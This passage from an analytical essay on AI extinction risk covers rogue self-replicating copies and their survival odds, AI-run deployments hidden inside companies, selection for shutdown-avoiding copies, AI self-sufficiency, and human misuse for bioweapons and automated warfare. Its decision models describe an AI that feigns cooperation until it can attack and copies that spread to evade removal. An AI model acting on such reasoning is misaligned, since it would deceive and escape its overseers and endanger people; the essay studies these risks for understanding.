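Growth would also slow by itself if the copies competed for the same work. Suppose income starts at $60 and falls by $1 for every 1,000 copies. With rent at $50 and 1% of copies shut down each day, the population stops growing when profit falls to $5 per copy, which happens at 5,000 copies. To reach five million, the agents would need a market a thousand times as large. Better agents could open up new markets, so this ceiling would rise as AI improved. But a large rogue population would also compete with AI systems that companies run legally, which don't have to hide.

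An AI that broke into computers would not have to pay for them, but its population would grow only if each copy made more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removed it. At the 9% success rate that Palisade measured at the second computer, a copy would need at least 12 attempts to do that. If a security team removed it after five, it would leave 0.45 copies on average, and the population would die out. Palisade's targets were easy, so copies would probably succeed less often on a real network. But Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

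### Whether a dangerous AI would need to copy itself

AI companies already run huge numbers of copies of their models to serve paying customers. A misaligned model inside such a company would have computers, electricity and copies of itself from the start. It could act on a large scale without replicating, provided that enough of its copies pursued the same end and the company didn't notice. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, a 2026 report from METR found that AI models could already run small rogue deployments inside AI companies. Such a deployment would use the company's machines without the company's knowledge. It might start extra copies, but it wouldn't have to steal the weights or find a computer elsewhere.

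The weakness of this position is that the operator can switch everything off. Copies made by a company all depend on the same owner, and often on the same few buildings. An AI that had escaped would be in the opposite situation, since it would be harder to stop but would have far fewer resources. It would also need more copies just to survive. If people have a 1% chance each day of finding a given computer, a single copy has only about a 3% chance of lasting a year. With 100 copies and independent searches, the chance that at least one survives is

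$$1 - \left(1 - 0.99^{365}\right)^{100} \approx 0.92.$$

A method that finds one copy may find them all, so the searches would not really be independent. That is a good reason for an escaped AI to spread across different kinds of computers, and for evaluators to test whether AIs can adapt.

Ten thousand AI copies that paid for their computing through small frauds would be a serious crime problem and a partial loss of control, but their existence alone wouldn't cause human extinction. They would still need the weapons, factories or helpers that RAND's scenarios require. Replication could help them get these by adding workers, but a company running the same model for its customers could also add those workers.

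A human attacker could also make the copies. Someone who wanted help designing a disease could run an open-weight model on ten rented computers, even if the model could not copy itself. Self-replication is therefore unnecessary if the AI acts from inside a company or works for people who pay for its computers. It would matter most for an AI that had no operator and had to keep running for months or years despite a serious attempt to stop it.

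AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but no longer does, while OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. These changes are consistent with the view that replication adds little to the danger of a model inside a company. They look less wise for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they have spread.

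### Natural selection among copies

Zador and LeCun argued that AI has no drive to survive because natural selection didn't make it. Replication might undermine this argument. If copies differ in ways that they pass on and that affect how well they spread, the ones that spread best will become more common. After enough generations, most of them might avoid shutdown and gather resources, even though no developer designed them to and no model worked out that it should.

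Natural selection requires differences that copies can inherit. Exact copies of a model's weights have no such differences, which is why Hintze didn't count them as evolving. But an agent also includes its instructions and the notes it has made, and these can change while the weights stay the same. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in Zhou and Freeman's study, copies of a small model read notes left by earlier copies, and their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. The copies improved by reading the notes, not because unsuccessful copies died out, so this was learning rather than selection. But it shows that agents can inherit something useful without any change to their weights.

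Selection could be slow. Suppose one copy in a thousand has notes that make it unusually persistent, and its descendants increase by 2% a day while the others increase by 1%. The persistent kind would need nearly two years to become half of the population. Developers release several generations of models in that time, so the population might be obsolete first. A larger advantage would work faster, and attempts to remove rogue copies could give such an advantage to copies that are hard to remove. If people shut down 5% of the ordinary copies every day and none of the persistent ones, and the two kinds were otherwise alike, the persistent kind would reach half of the population in about four and a half months.

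Selection can also favour systems that serve people. The theoretical biologist alexwasburne, in *A Biologist’s Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, points out that tools have always replicated and evolved through people, who made more of the obsidian blades and telephones they found useful. AI models already spread in this way, which HumanProgress likened to domestication, and people would make few copies or successors of a model that fought its users. But this kind of selection could also favour models that flatter their users or hide their mistakes. The argument that AI systems could come to seek survival without being designed to is strongest for copies that obtain their own computers, and no such population is known to exist.

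Even there, selection would favour traits that help copies spread, and these need not include a wish to harm people. But the copies' dependence on human data centres would be a weak safeguard, because natural selection cannot act on harm that has not yet happened. Copies that grew quickly by damaging something they all depended on could outnumber the more careful ones until the damage affected them all.

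## Self-sufficiency

An AI with copies on a million computers would still depend on the people who supply those computers with electricity and spare parts. If it killed everyone, the copies would stop running unless machines could take over that work. RAND listed the ability to survive without people as one of its four requirements, and Blair Fix bases most of his argument on it.

### What keeps an AI running

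An AI's most urgent need is electricity. A data centre gets it from a grid, and the grid's power stations need fuel, operators and constant repairs. The AI also needs replacement chips. Most AI systems run on graphics processing units (GPUs), and Heninger estimates in a post for AI Impacts that these last about five to seven years. To replace them, somebody has to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into the wafers in a chip factory. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are in different parts of the world.

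| What the AI needs | What people do now | If everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Deliver fuel, run power stations, mend lines | The grid would probably fail within days or weeks |
| Working data centres | Replace broken parts, maintain the cooling | Machines would drop out over months |
| New chips | Run the fabs and adjust their machines | Existing chips would wear out over years |
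| Raw materials | Mine, refine and transport them | Factories would use up their stocks |

The times are rough guesses, and they assume that each need fails separately, although the needs depend on one another. A fab needs electricity, and a power station needs electronics from a fab. Clara Collier, who chaired a debate on the subject for Asterisk, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. An AI that had automated 99 of 100 essential jobs would therefore not be self-sufficient, though it might have years to work out how to do the last one.

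### The argument from dependence

In a 2023 essay for Economics from the Top Down, Fix asks what the AI would eat for breakfast. People can eat breakfast because farmers and drivers supply the food and the body's cells can digest it, though hardly anyone understands how all of this works. Fix uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for such abilities. He thinks machines have learned to imitate the conscious skills we call intelligence, such as mathematics and language, but have none of the underlying competence that keeps people alive. If people stopped repairing ChatGPT's servers and cut the power, he expects its intelligence would last a few seconds.

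Fix is right that AI depends on people, but his reasons for thinking it always must are weaker. He listed driving among the humble skills that machines struggle with, and robot taxis now carry passengers in several cities. An AI also wouldn't need anything like a cell's metabolism, because industry does that job for machines. People built industry in a few centuries, largely by understanding what they were doing. Whether an AI could run it is an engineering question, and a billion years of evolution may have little to do with the answer.

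Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues make a different biological argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They say that one species drives another to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat, and that AI was doing none of these in 2023. They argue that because people give AI its resources, a superintelligence would presumably see that it needs us as we need the plants that produce our oxygen. They conclude that mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, is far more likely to evolve than competition.

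An AI that depended on people could still kill most of them, just as people depend on plants but have cleared many forests. It would need only the people who keep it running. If 50 million people were enough to run its industry and feed themselves, its dependence on them would give it no reason to spare the other 99.4% of the world's population. That dependence would prevent extinction, since 50 million people could easily rebuild the population, but it would allow a catastrophe worse than any in history.

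Mutualism can also end. Farmers kept horses to pull ploughs, but kept far fewer once they had tractors. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might likewise decide that people were a drain on resources if machines did everything from mining to laying internet cables. They are reassured by how long this would take, because people could intervene at each major step towards full automation.

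Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger concedes much more to the other side, supposing that an AI could make everyone on Earth fall over dead in the same second, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, once described. Heninger argues that the AI would still not have won, because both sides can lose a conflict, and calls murdering all humans "suicide" for the AI.

The AI might be able to learn to run the grid and the fabs after everyone was dead, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people couldn't run a fab either. If the AI practised beforehand, people would be much more likely to notice, because chip production is harder to hide than a deceptive intention. It could persuade or force the experts to work for it until it had learned their jobs, but they live all over the world and all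 of them would have to cooperate.

The point about detection depends on the AI having to practise in secret. If companies employ it to run power stations and chip factories, it can practise in full view, and the companies will correct its mistakes. Similarly, the checkpoints work only if the people who reach them are willing to stop. People would see full automation coming, but they would also be building it, and somebody would be making money at each step.

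### How soon AI could do without people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. If a plague killed every human in early 2036, she thinks the machines could probably go on growing and evolving for centuries.

Self-sufficiency in this sense requires enough robots as well as the ability to operate them. Suppose that AI systems could operate robots well enough to maintain every power station, but people were still doing the work when the plague struck. The AI systems might not be able to build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra doesn't expect people to keep doing such work for more than a couple of years after AI systems could take over, because AI companies and their suppliers would race to automate.

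Her definition also requires the population to keep growing indefinitely, which means finding new materials and energy, coping with its own pollution, and perhaps preparing for geomagnetic storms that could damage its equipment. An AI that only had to last long enough to find the last human survivors could manage with much less, perhaps a few years of stored fuel and spare parts.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated the forecast with Cotra in Asterisk. Lee's median estimate for the arrival of self-sufficient AI is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never arriving.

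Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects their AI limits them more than their bodies do, in which case better AI could make existing designs useful quite quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also a long way from good enough. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing. But Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs, perhaps after people had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

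Repair worries Lee even more. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, while a robot might have to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A small model shows how much this matters for self-sufficiency. Suppose that a robot works for $w$ hours between breakdowns and that each repair takes $m$ hours of other robots' time. Repairs then use up a share

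$$\frac{m}{w}$$

of all the work the robots can do. If they run for 40 hours between breakdowns and a repair takes 10, a quarter of their time goes on repairs. If a repair takes 50 hours, the share is 125%, and the population will run down however large it is, because every extra robot brings its own breakdowns. Robots that ran for 4,000 hours could afford the same 50-hour repair easily, at a cost of about 1% of their time. (This leaves out the work of making spare parts, which could be considerable.)

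Lee has seen promising machines spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he reported on small delivery robots that carried lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Brooks makes the same point about robot taxis, and says that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

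### Unwritten knowledge and the last human workers

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. An AI that had read every textbook would lack this knowledge too.

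Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these jobs before then, because fabs can't keep up with the demand for AI chips and automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would speed up a fab much, since he expects that most of its routine work is already automated and that the remaining workers are there for when something goes wrong.

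Cotra's second answer depends heavily on how much time the AI has. An AI that loses its electricity within weeks can't spend ten years learning to make chips. If it had a secure power supply and enough chips for five years, it would have time to fail and try again many times. The most important unwritten knowledge is therefore what the AI would need first, which probably concerns power stations more than chip factories.

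The two also disagree about how many people an AI would need on the way to self-sufficiency. Cotra suggests that an AI civilisation could have millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who would wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI told them. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because even if a robot can do 99% of a job, somebody has to be there for the other 1%, and a few thousand people couldn't cover every place where that work comes up, such as a mine in Chile or the top of a telephone pole.

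Lee thinks AI could direct the whole of society in this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, if people tolerated it. *The industrial explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before fully automatic factories, because it only requires AI to think better. An AI at that stage could not survive without people, but it might already have enormous power over its workers.

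The more workers an AI depends on, the more that dependence protects people. Tens of millions of workers could strike, and an AI would struggle to coerce them all, whereas it could much more easily threaten or bribe a few hundred. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and would like someone to measure the number properly and track it over time.

### Robots in 2026

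Some of what Cotra and Lee want to watch can already be measured. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, but that factories and warehouses were still using the robots mostly experimentally.

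Most of these robots do nothing that would keep a power station running. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports a different count, which puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%. The two firms may classify robots differently, since renting out a robot for entertainment is also a commercial use.

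Forecasters expect rapid growth. IDC (2026) predicts that annual shipments will pass 510,000 by 2030. Counterpoint expects about 50,000 for 2026, so production would have to grow by about 79% a year. At that rate, manufacturers would make about

$$50{,}000 \times 1.79^{10} \approx 17 \text{ million}$$

robots in 2036, and nearly 40 million in total between 2026 and then. That is in the range of the tens of millions of people whom Cotra thinks AI needs now, so her forecast isn't absurd on numbers alone. But the calculation extends a four-year forecast to ten years, and it counts a robot that greets visitors at an amusement park as equal to an electrician.

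Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts a record 5 million in operation, and factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025. According to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, most of them conventional machines. This fits Lee's expectation that companies will prefer specialised robots with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns. If he is right, industry could become almost fully automatic and still stop without people. He therefore thinks humanoid robots are the development to watch, because they could take over that person's job.

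Robot hands are improving too. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* (2026) describes a robot that uses vision and force sensing to plug memory cards into servers, and reports that a Shanghai factory already uses the system. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* (2026) describes a new robot hand with touch sensors over its whole surface. An AI would need to repair its own servers, and finding out why a server has failed is much harder than repeatedly fitting a card into a slot in the same factory.

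We would learn more from durability figures than from shipments or demonstrations, but manufacturers publish few of them. AgiBot, which shipped the most humanoids of any company in the first half of 2026, told the Global Times that building a prototype and organising its long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

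*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that an AI would need to sustain itself, including self-repair, spare parts, a lasting energy supply and self-replication. Yamakawa asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate how difficult each would be to achieve, from 1 (months or a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century). In most runs, the models rated the technologies as much harder to achieve without human help. Yamakawa concluded that an AI working alone would probably need more than 100 years to become self-sustaining at the current level of technology, and that human help could greatly shorten this.

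This is weak evidence, as Yamakawa himself warns. The ratings came from language models far less capable than today's, and one of the two Gemini runs reversed the pattern, rating most of the technologies easiest for AI working alone in space. The list is also an odd one for judging survival, since it includes the ability to follow human ethics, which an AI would not need after killing everyone. The finding about human help is more useful, because it implies that an AI that wanted to become self-sufficient would have a strong reason to get people to build what it needed before turning against them.

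### Rebuilding from salvage

One commenter on Heninger's post thought it overstated the difficulties because Heninger hadn't tried to solve them from the AI's point of view. An AI planning for its own survival might let the existing grid and supply chains collapse, then start again from what was left.

In one hypothetical scenario, everyone is dead, and the only working AI is as clever as a brilliant scientist and runs on a single chip. It has a solar panel and two crude robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and each new set runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots out of car parts and repair each other. Solar panels can last 25 or 30 years, and chips might last much longer than usual if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. With nobody left to stop it, the AI could take as long as it liked to learn to make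 chips.

An AI could also make chips in ways that no company would choose. A modern fab is complicated partly because it has to make chips cheaply. Electron-beam lithography, which draws circuits with a beam of electrons, is far too slow for mass production, but the equipment is easier to build. An AI with no competitors could make up for the low speed by filling warehouses with these machines.

Critics of this scenario point out that all the salvaged equipment comes from an industry that no longer exists. Power stations would fail within weeks or months, and robots would wear out with no factory to supply parts. Solar panels could largely solve the power problem, although the AI would have to rewire many of them because home systems often shut down when the grid does. Replacing the robots is harder, because a robot built from scrap by another scrap robot will probably be less precise than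 the one that made it. Suppose that 200 robots each build 1.5 successors before they break, and that each generation builds 20% fewer per robot than the one before. The population grows from 200 to 300 and then 360, but falls to about 346, then 265, and eventually dies out. To avoid this, the AI would have to learn to build better robots faster than its materials got worse.

The AI's size matters even more. If it can salvage $S$ chips, each chip lasts $L$ years, and it runs $n$ of them at a time, its supply lasts

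$$T = \frac{S L}{n}$$

years, assuming that chips don't spoil in storage. With 10 million chips that each last 6 years, an AI that ran 100,000 at a time would have 600 years to learn how to make more. If it needed 5 million at a time, it would have 12. The scenario is therefore fairly plausible for a very efficient AI and much less so for one that resembles today's largest systems, which run on expensive servers in data centres.

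Even in the favourable case, chips would probably come last. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has summarised a proposal for a self-sustaining robotic industry on the Moon that would take six generations of machines over a few decades. The early generations make products such as gases, crude alloys and solar cells, and only the sixth makes all its own electronics. An AI on Earth would have better raw materials and plenty of abandoned machinery, but unlike the Moon industry, it wouldn't have people sending it whatever it couldn't make.

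So an AI might survive without first automating the economy. But it is much less clear that the AI would be confident of surviving, and an AI that cared about its future would want that confidence.

### When dependence would deter an AI

Suppose that an AI values living alongside people at 40, a world in which it survives without them at 100, and a world in which everyone dies and it soon stops working at 0. If its chance of surviving alone is $p$, attacking is worth $100p$ on average. It does better by attacking only if

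$$100p > 40, \quad \text{so} \quad p > 0.4.$$

By Heninger's argument, an AI that put its chance of rebuilding from salvage at 10% would leave people alone, even though it would prefer a world without them.

The threshold changes with the AI's other prospects. If $C$ is the value of coexistence, $W$ the value of surviving alone and $F$ the value of dying along with everyone else, an attack is worthwhile when

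$$p > \frac{C - F}{W - F}.$$

| Situation | $C$ | $W$ | $F$ | The AI attacks if $p$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 100 | 0 | 40% |
| It expects a 50% chance of being shut down | 20 | 100 | 0 | 20% |
| People offer it a better life | 80 | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Dying with everyone else is worth something to it | 40 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| It wants people gone and doesn't care if it survives | 40 | 100 | 100 | Any value |

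The second row poses a problem for safety policy. A credible threat to switch off a misbehaving AI may keep it obedient, but an AI that expects to be switched off whatever it does has less to lose by disobeying. Yamakawa sees a similar conflict in deliberately delaying AI self-sufficiency. Delay would let people keep their physical skills as a bargaining chip, but an AI that meant to survive might resist it.

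In the last row, dependence doesn't deter the AI at all. But an AI without a survival instinct isn't necessarily dangerous. If the AI valued coexistence at 120, it would have no reason to attack, whether or not it expected to survive.

The model so far gives the AI only two choices, and this makes dependence look safer than it is. The AI could also cooperate until it no longer needed people. Suppose that its chance of surviving alone is 10% now and will be 90% in ten years, and that people have a 30% chance of shutting it down before then. If being shut down is worth 0 to it, attacking now is worth 10. Cooperating for good is worth $0.7 \times 40 = 28$. Cooperating for ten years and then attacking is worth

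$$0.7 \times 0.9 \times 100 = 63.$$

The AI in this example does best by waiting, and during those ten years it would look just like an AI that valued mutualism. Its dependence gives people time to find out what the AI wants or to change it, but they might also use that time to build the robots that make people unnecessary.

Deterrence also requires the AI to judge its chances of survival correctly. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models kept treating the real internet as a simulation despite strong evidence that it was real. An AI that put its chance of surviving at 60% when it was really 5% would attack, and it would probably die along with its victims.

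### When an AI would need to survive alone

The case for requiring self-sufficiency is strong for an AI that deliberately kills people to stop them from interfering with its long-term goals. Such an AI needs to survive afterwards, so it should wait until it can do so alone or has a good chance of learning how. Cotra says that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out the last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us." This argument explains why a sensible AI would wait, but it doesn't show that an AI that didn't wait would fail to kill anyone.

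An AI could take over the world without being self-sufficient, since it could make people maintain it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes this from an AI that wants to rule a world without people, which needs robots that work without human help, and from one that kills everyone and itself, which doesn't.

Heninger treats the last outcome as a kind of murder-suicide. Humans sometimes commit murder-suicide, so intelligence alone doesn't prevent it. Heninger also argues that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power, which is one of the main reasons to expect an AI to kill people. That seems right for an AI acting on its own plans. The argument is less reassuring about an AI that carries out somebody else's plan, or that causes a disaster while completing a short task, because neither has to consider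 its own long-term future.

However, an AI that didn't expect to survive would have to set all the killing in motion before its power failed, because it could not search for isolated survivors afterwards.

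## How a tool without these properties could contribute to extinction

An AI that killed everyone for its own reasons might need to outlive its victims, but a tool would need to work only until its users had finished with it, and people would supply its electricity until then. People could also supply each of the five properties that the sceptics say the AI must have itself.

| If the AI can't | Who could do it instead | What might stop them |
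|---|---|---|
| Follow a plan for years | A government, army or cult that gives it one task after another | Members leave, quarrel or talk |
| Keep itself running | The company that owns the data centre | The company cuts the customer off, or its staff die |
| Copy itself | Anyone who can rent more computers | Suppliers check who is renting |
| Defend itself | A state that guards its own military systems | A stronger state |
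| Want to harm people | The user | Hardly anyone wants everyone dead |

Let $R$ be everything that some route to extinction requires, $A$ what the AI can supply and $H$ what people can supply. The sceptics assume that the AI must do everything, so that $R \subseteq A$. In fact the route is open if

$$R \subseteq A \cup H.$$

An AI opens a route to extinction only if people could not have met all the route's requirements without it. The missing requirement is usually knowledge, speed or labour, none of which is on the sceptics' list of agency, self-reproduction and emotions.

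Some sceptics accept part of this argument. Milton Mueller offers AI systems' dependence on people as reassurance, but a dangerous tool would also have people to maintain it. Richards and colleagues go further and call mass death from the misuse of AI well short of superintelligence "a real possibility", though they don't say that it could kill everyone.

A tool without these properties depends on people to direct and maintain it, and an extinction would kill those people too. A maintenance crew can keep a server running while somebody plans an attack, but not after the attack has killed the crew. A tool could therefore contribute to extinction only if the harm would continue without it, or if its users lived long enough to cause the remaining deaths.

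### Sorting the routes by who intends the killing

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman address people who hear about extinction from AI and ask "But how?". They sort the possibilities into five categories by who, if anyone, intends to kill, and give one invented story for each. "Omnicide" is the killing of all or almost all humans, so some of their cases might leave enough survivors to rebuild.

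| Who intends to kill | What happens | Which of the five properties the machines have |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines cover farmland with solar panels, and people starve | They maintain themselves and kill people who resist |
| States | Drone fleets answer every border violation with a bigger attack | They act without direction and fight on as people die |
| Institutions | A robotics company at war with its government releases a disease | They build more robots, but people direct them |
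| Individuals | Small groups rehearse a worldwide attack in simulated worlds, then carry it out | None that the story depends on |
| The AI | AI systems take over, build a robot economy and use people as raw material | All or nearly all |

Critch and Tsimerman's categories cover every case, since either somebody intends to kill or nobody does. But they sort only by motive, which is one of the five properties, and this limits them. In four of the five stories, the AI has no motive of its own to kill, yet in three of those four, machines run mines, factories or armies largely by themselves. AI is purely a tool only in the story of the small groups with simulated worlds, which gives the least detail about how the killing works.

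The robotics company's staff keep a vaccine for themselves and hope to bargain with it. They do not want everyone dead, but the bargaining fails and most people die. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person but kills another is still a murderer. Including such cases means there are many more possible culprits, because very few people want human extinction, but governments have threatened one another with mass death for decades as a matter of policy.

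Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, published by the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, is a longer collection of cases in which human decisions are the main cause. It separates these from accidents such as a takeover by a misaligned AI. Martin rates wars as highly severe and moderately plausible, lasting worldwide totalitarianism as severe but unlikely, and "decay", in which society becomes steadily more fragile, as likely but less severe. In one decay scenario, a hacker group's virus spreads from one country's banks through AI systems worldwide, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money.

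Martin describes the ratings as intuition, not rigorous analysis. The pattern is still plausible, because a more ordinary failure is easier to imagine happening, but it is harder to see how it would kill everyone. The subject is also unsettled. In a survey that Martin used as a starting point, researchers assigned about 40% of the probability to war, misuse and "other" scenarios, and their median confidence in their own answers was 2 out of 7.

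### Deliberate misuse

Some groups openly welcome human extinction. Critch and Tsimerman name one, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children, not to kill them. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, says there is so little terrorism because most people don't want to commit it. According to the article, those who do rarely have the expertise for a biological attack.

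Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears that AI will give people who want to cause mass harm the skill to do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people in the world would release a deadly disease if they could, and that one in 10,000 people has the skill. The expected number of people with both the motive and the skill is then 0.2. If AI gave the skill to one person in 100, the expected number would rise to 20, even if the number of people with the motive stayed at 2,000.

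So a lot depends on how much AI helps people beyond what they can do with the internet alone, which researchers call "uplift". In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult computer-based biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Work done with AI was 4.16 times as accurate as work done without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

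A ratio can make a poor result sound impressive because it leaves out the starting point. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives absolute scores for one of these tests, on solving problems in virology experiments. Novices with AI averaged 28%, which beat the experts' 22% but still meant they got most of it wrong. The latest models scored 55% to 61% with no human involved, so the novices were lowering the models' scores.

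The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar result for writing laboratory instructions. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely", but odds differ from probability. If 20% succeed without AI, their odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of about 1.18, which is a 54% chance. That would make success 2.7 times as likely, which is still a large effect.

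None of this involves laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

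With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI got in the way, to 2.62. (An earlier laboratory pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was also too small to give a statistically significant answer.)

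One explanation is that laboratory work depends on know-how that nobody can pick up from text. Another is that the models often gave bad advice, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* when they went back through the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and that 12 of them went on to succeed, a rate of 21%. But only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical step could have been as high as 41%. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

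This considerably weakens the reassuring reading of the trial but doesn't reverse it, because some of the people who started with the wrong materials would presumably have failed anyway. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on inexperience for security. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) still predicts that AI will help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training may gain more than novices, since they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

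Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. When Anthropic tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of non-experts, the teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of a hypothetical attack plan, but every plan had critical gaps. Self-reported uplift is weak evidence, and plans with critical gaps don't show that the teams could have built a weapon. A laboratory trial as large as Hong and colleagues' with the models of late 2026 would be the most informative evidence, but nobody has published one yet.

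Even a trial in which every novice succeeded would measure only one stage of an attack. To cause extinction, an attacker would still have to reach isolated communities, as the AI would in RAND's disease scenario. A terrorist with an obedient AI and no army is less able to do that than an AI that controls robots. The trials are therefore much better evidence about the risk of a terrible epidemic than about the risk of extinction.

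Defenders can also use these models. In another of Anthropic's exercises, pairs of one biologist and one expert in using AI planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in crop disease beat all three pairs that had one. The pairs had 16 hours to produce plans that expert graders thought would have taken an average of about 72 working days without AI. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, Britain is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more.

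Whether AI favours defence depends on which step is slow. AI can speed up vaccine design, but people still have to make and distribute billions of doses, while an attacker doesn't have to distribute a disease that spreads by itself. But defenders can work openly with thousands of colleagues, and some of the best defences, such as masks and clean air, don't require anyone to identify the disease first.

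### Mistakes in military systems

Someone who wants to cause harm would want a capable tool, but a less capable AI may be more dangerous in a military accident, where nobody wants the outcome. Richards and colleagues think a flawed, "not-so-intelligent" AI would be more likely to cause a disaster in a system that could launch nuclear weapons. They compare it to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs whenever certain conditions stored on a tape are met.

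Suppose that an early-warning system checks for incoming missiles once an hour and wrongly reports an attack once in a million checks. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so it will raise a false alarm about once every 114 years. If real attacks come once every 1,000 years on average, and the system always detects them, about nine alarms in ten will be false. If a second system made a hundredth as many mistakes, about 92% of its alarms would be real. Neither system has a motive, so the second is safer only because it makes fewer mistakes.

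In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought it odd that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five, and correctly reported a malfunction. An automatic launch system would have had nobody in Petrov's position to question the warning, and it would need to act alone for only a few minutes rather than years.

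The danger grows when two automatic systems face each other. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, leaders show toughness by writing strict rules into their drone fleets, and the fleets respond too strongly. Suppose that each side answers an attack with one $r$ times as large. If $r$ is below 1, the exchange dies down, and the attacks add up to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

times the first one. At $r = 0.8$ that is five times. At $r = 1.2$ the attacks never stop growing, and the twentieth response is 38 times as large as the original attack. If people made each decision over a week, they would have months to calm things down. Machines that responded every minute would get there in twenty minutes.

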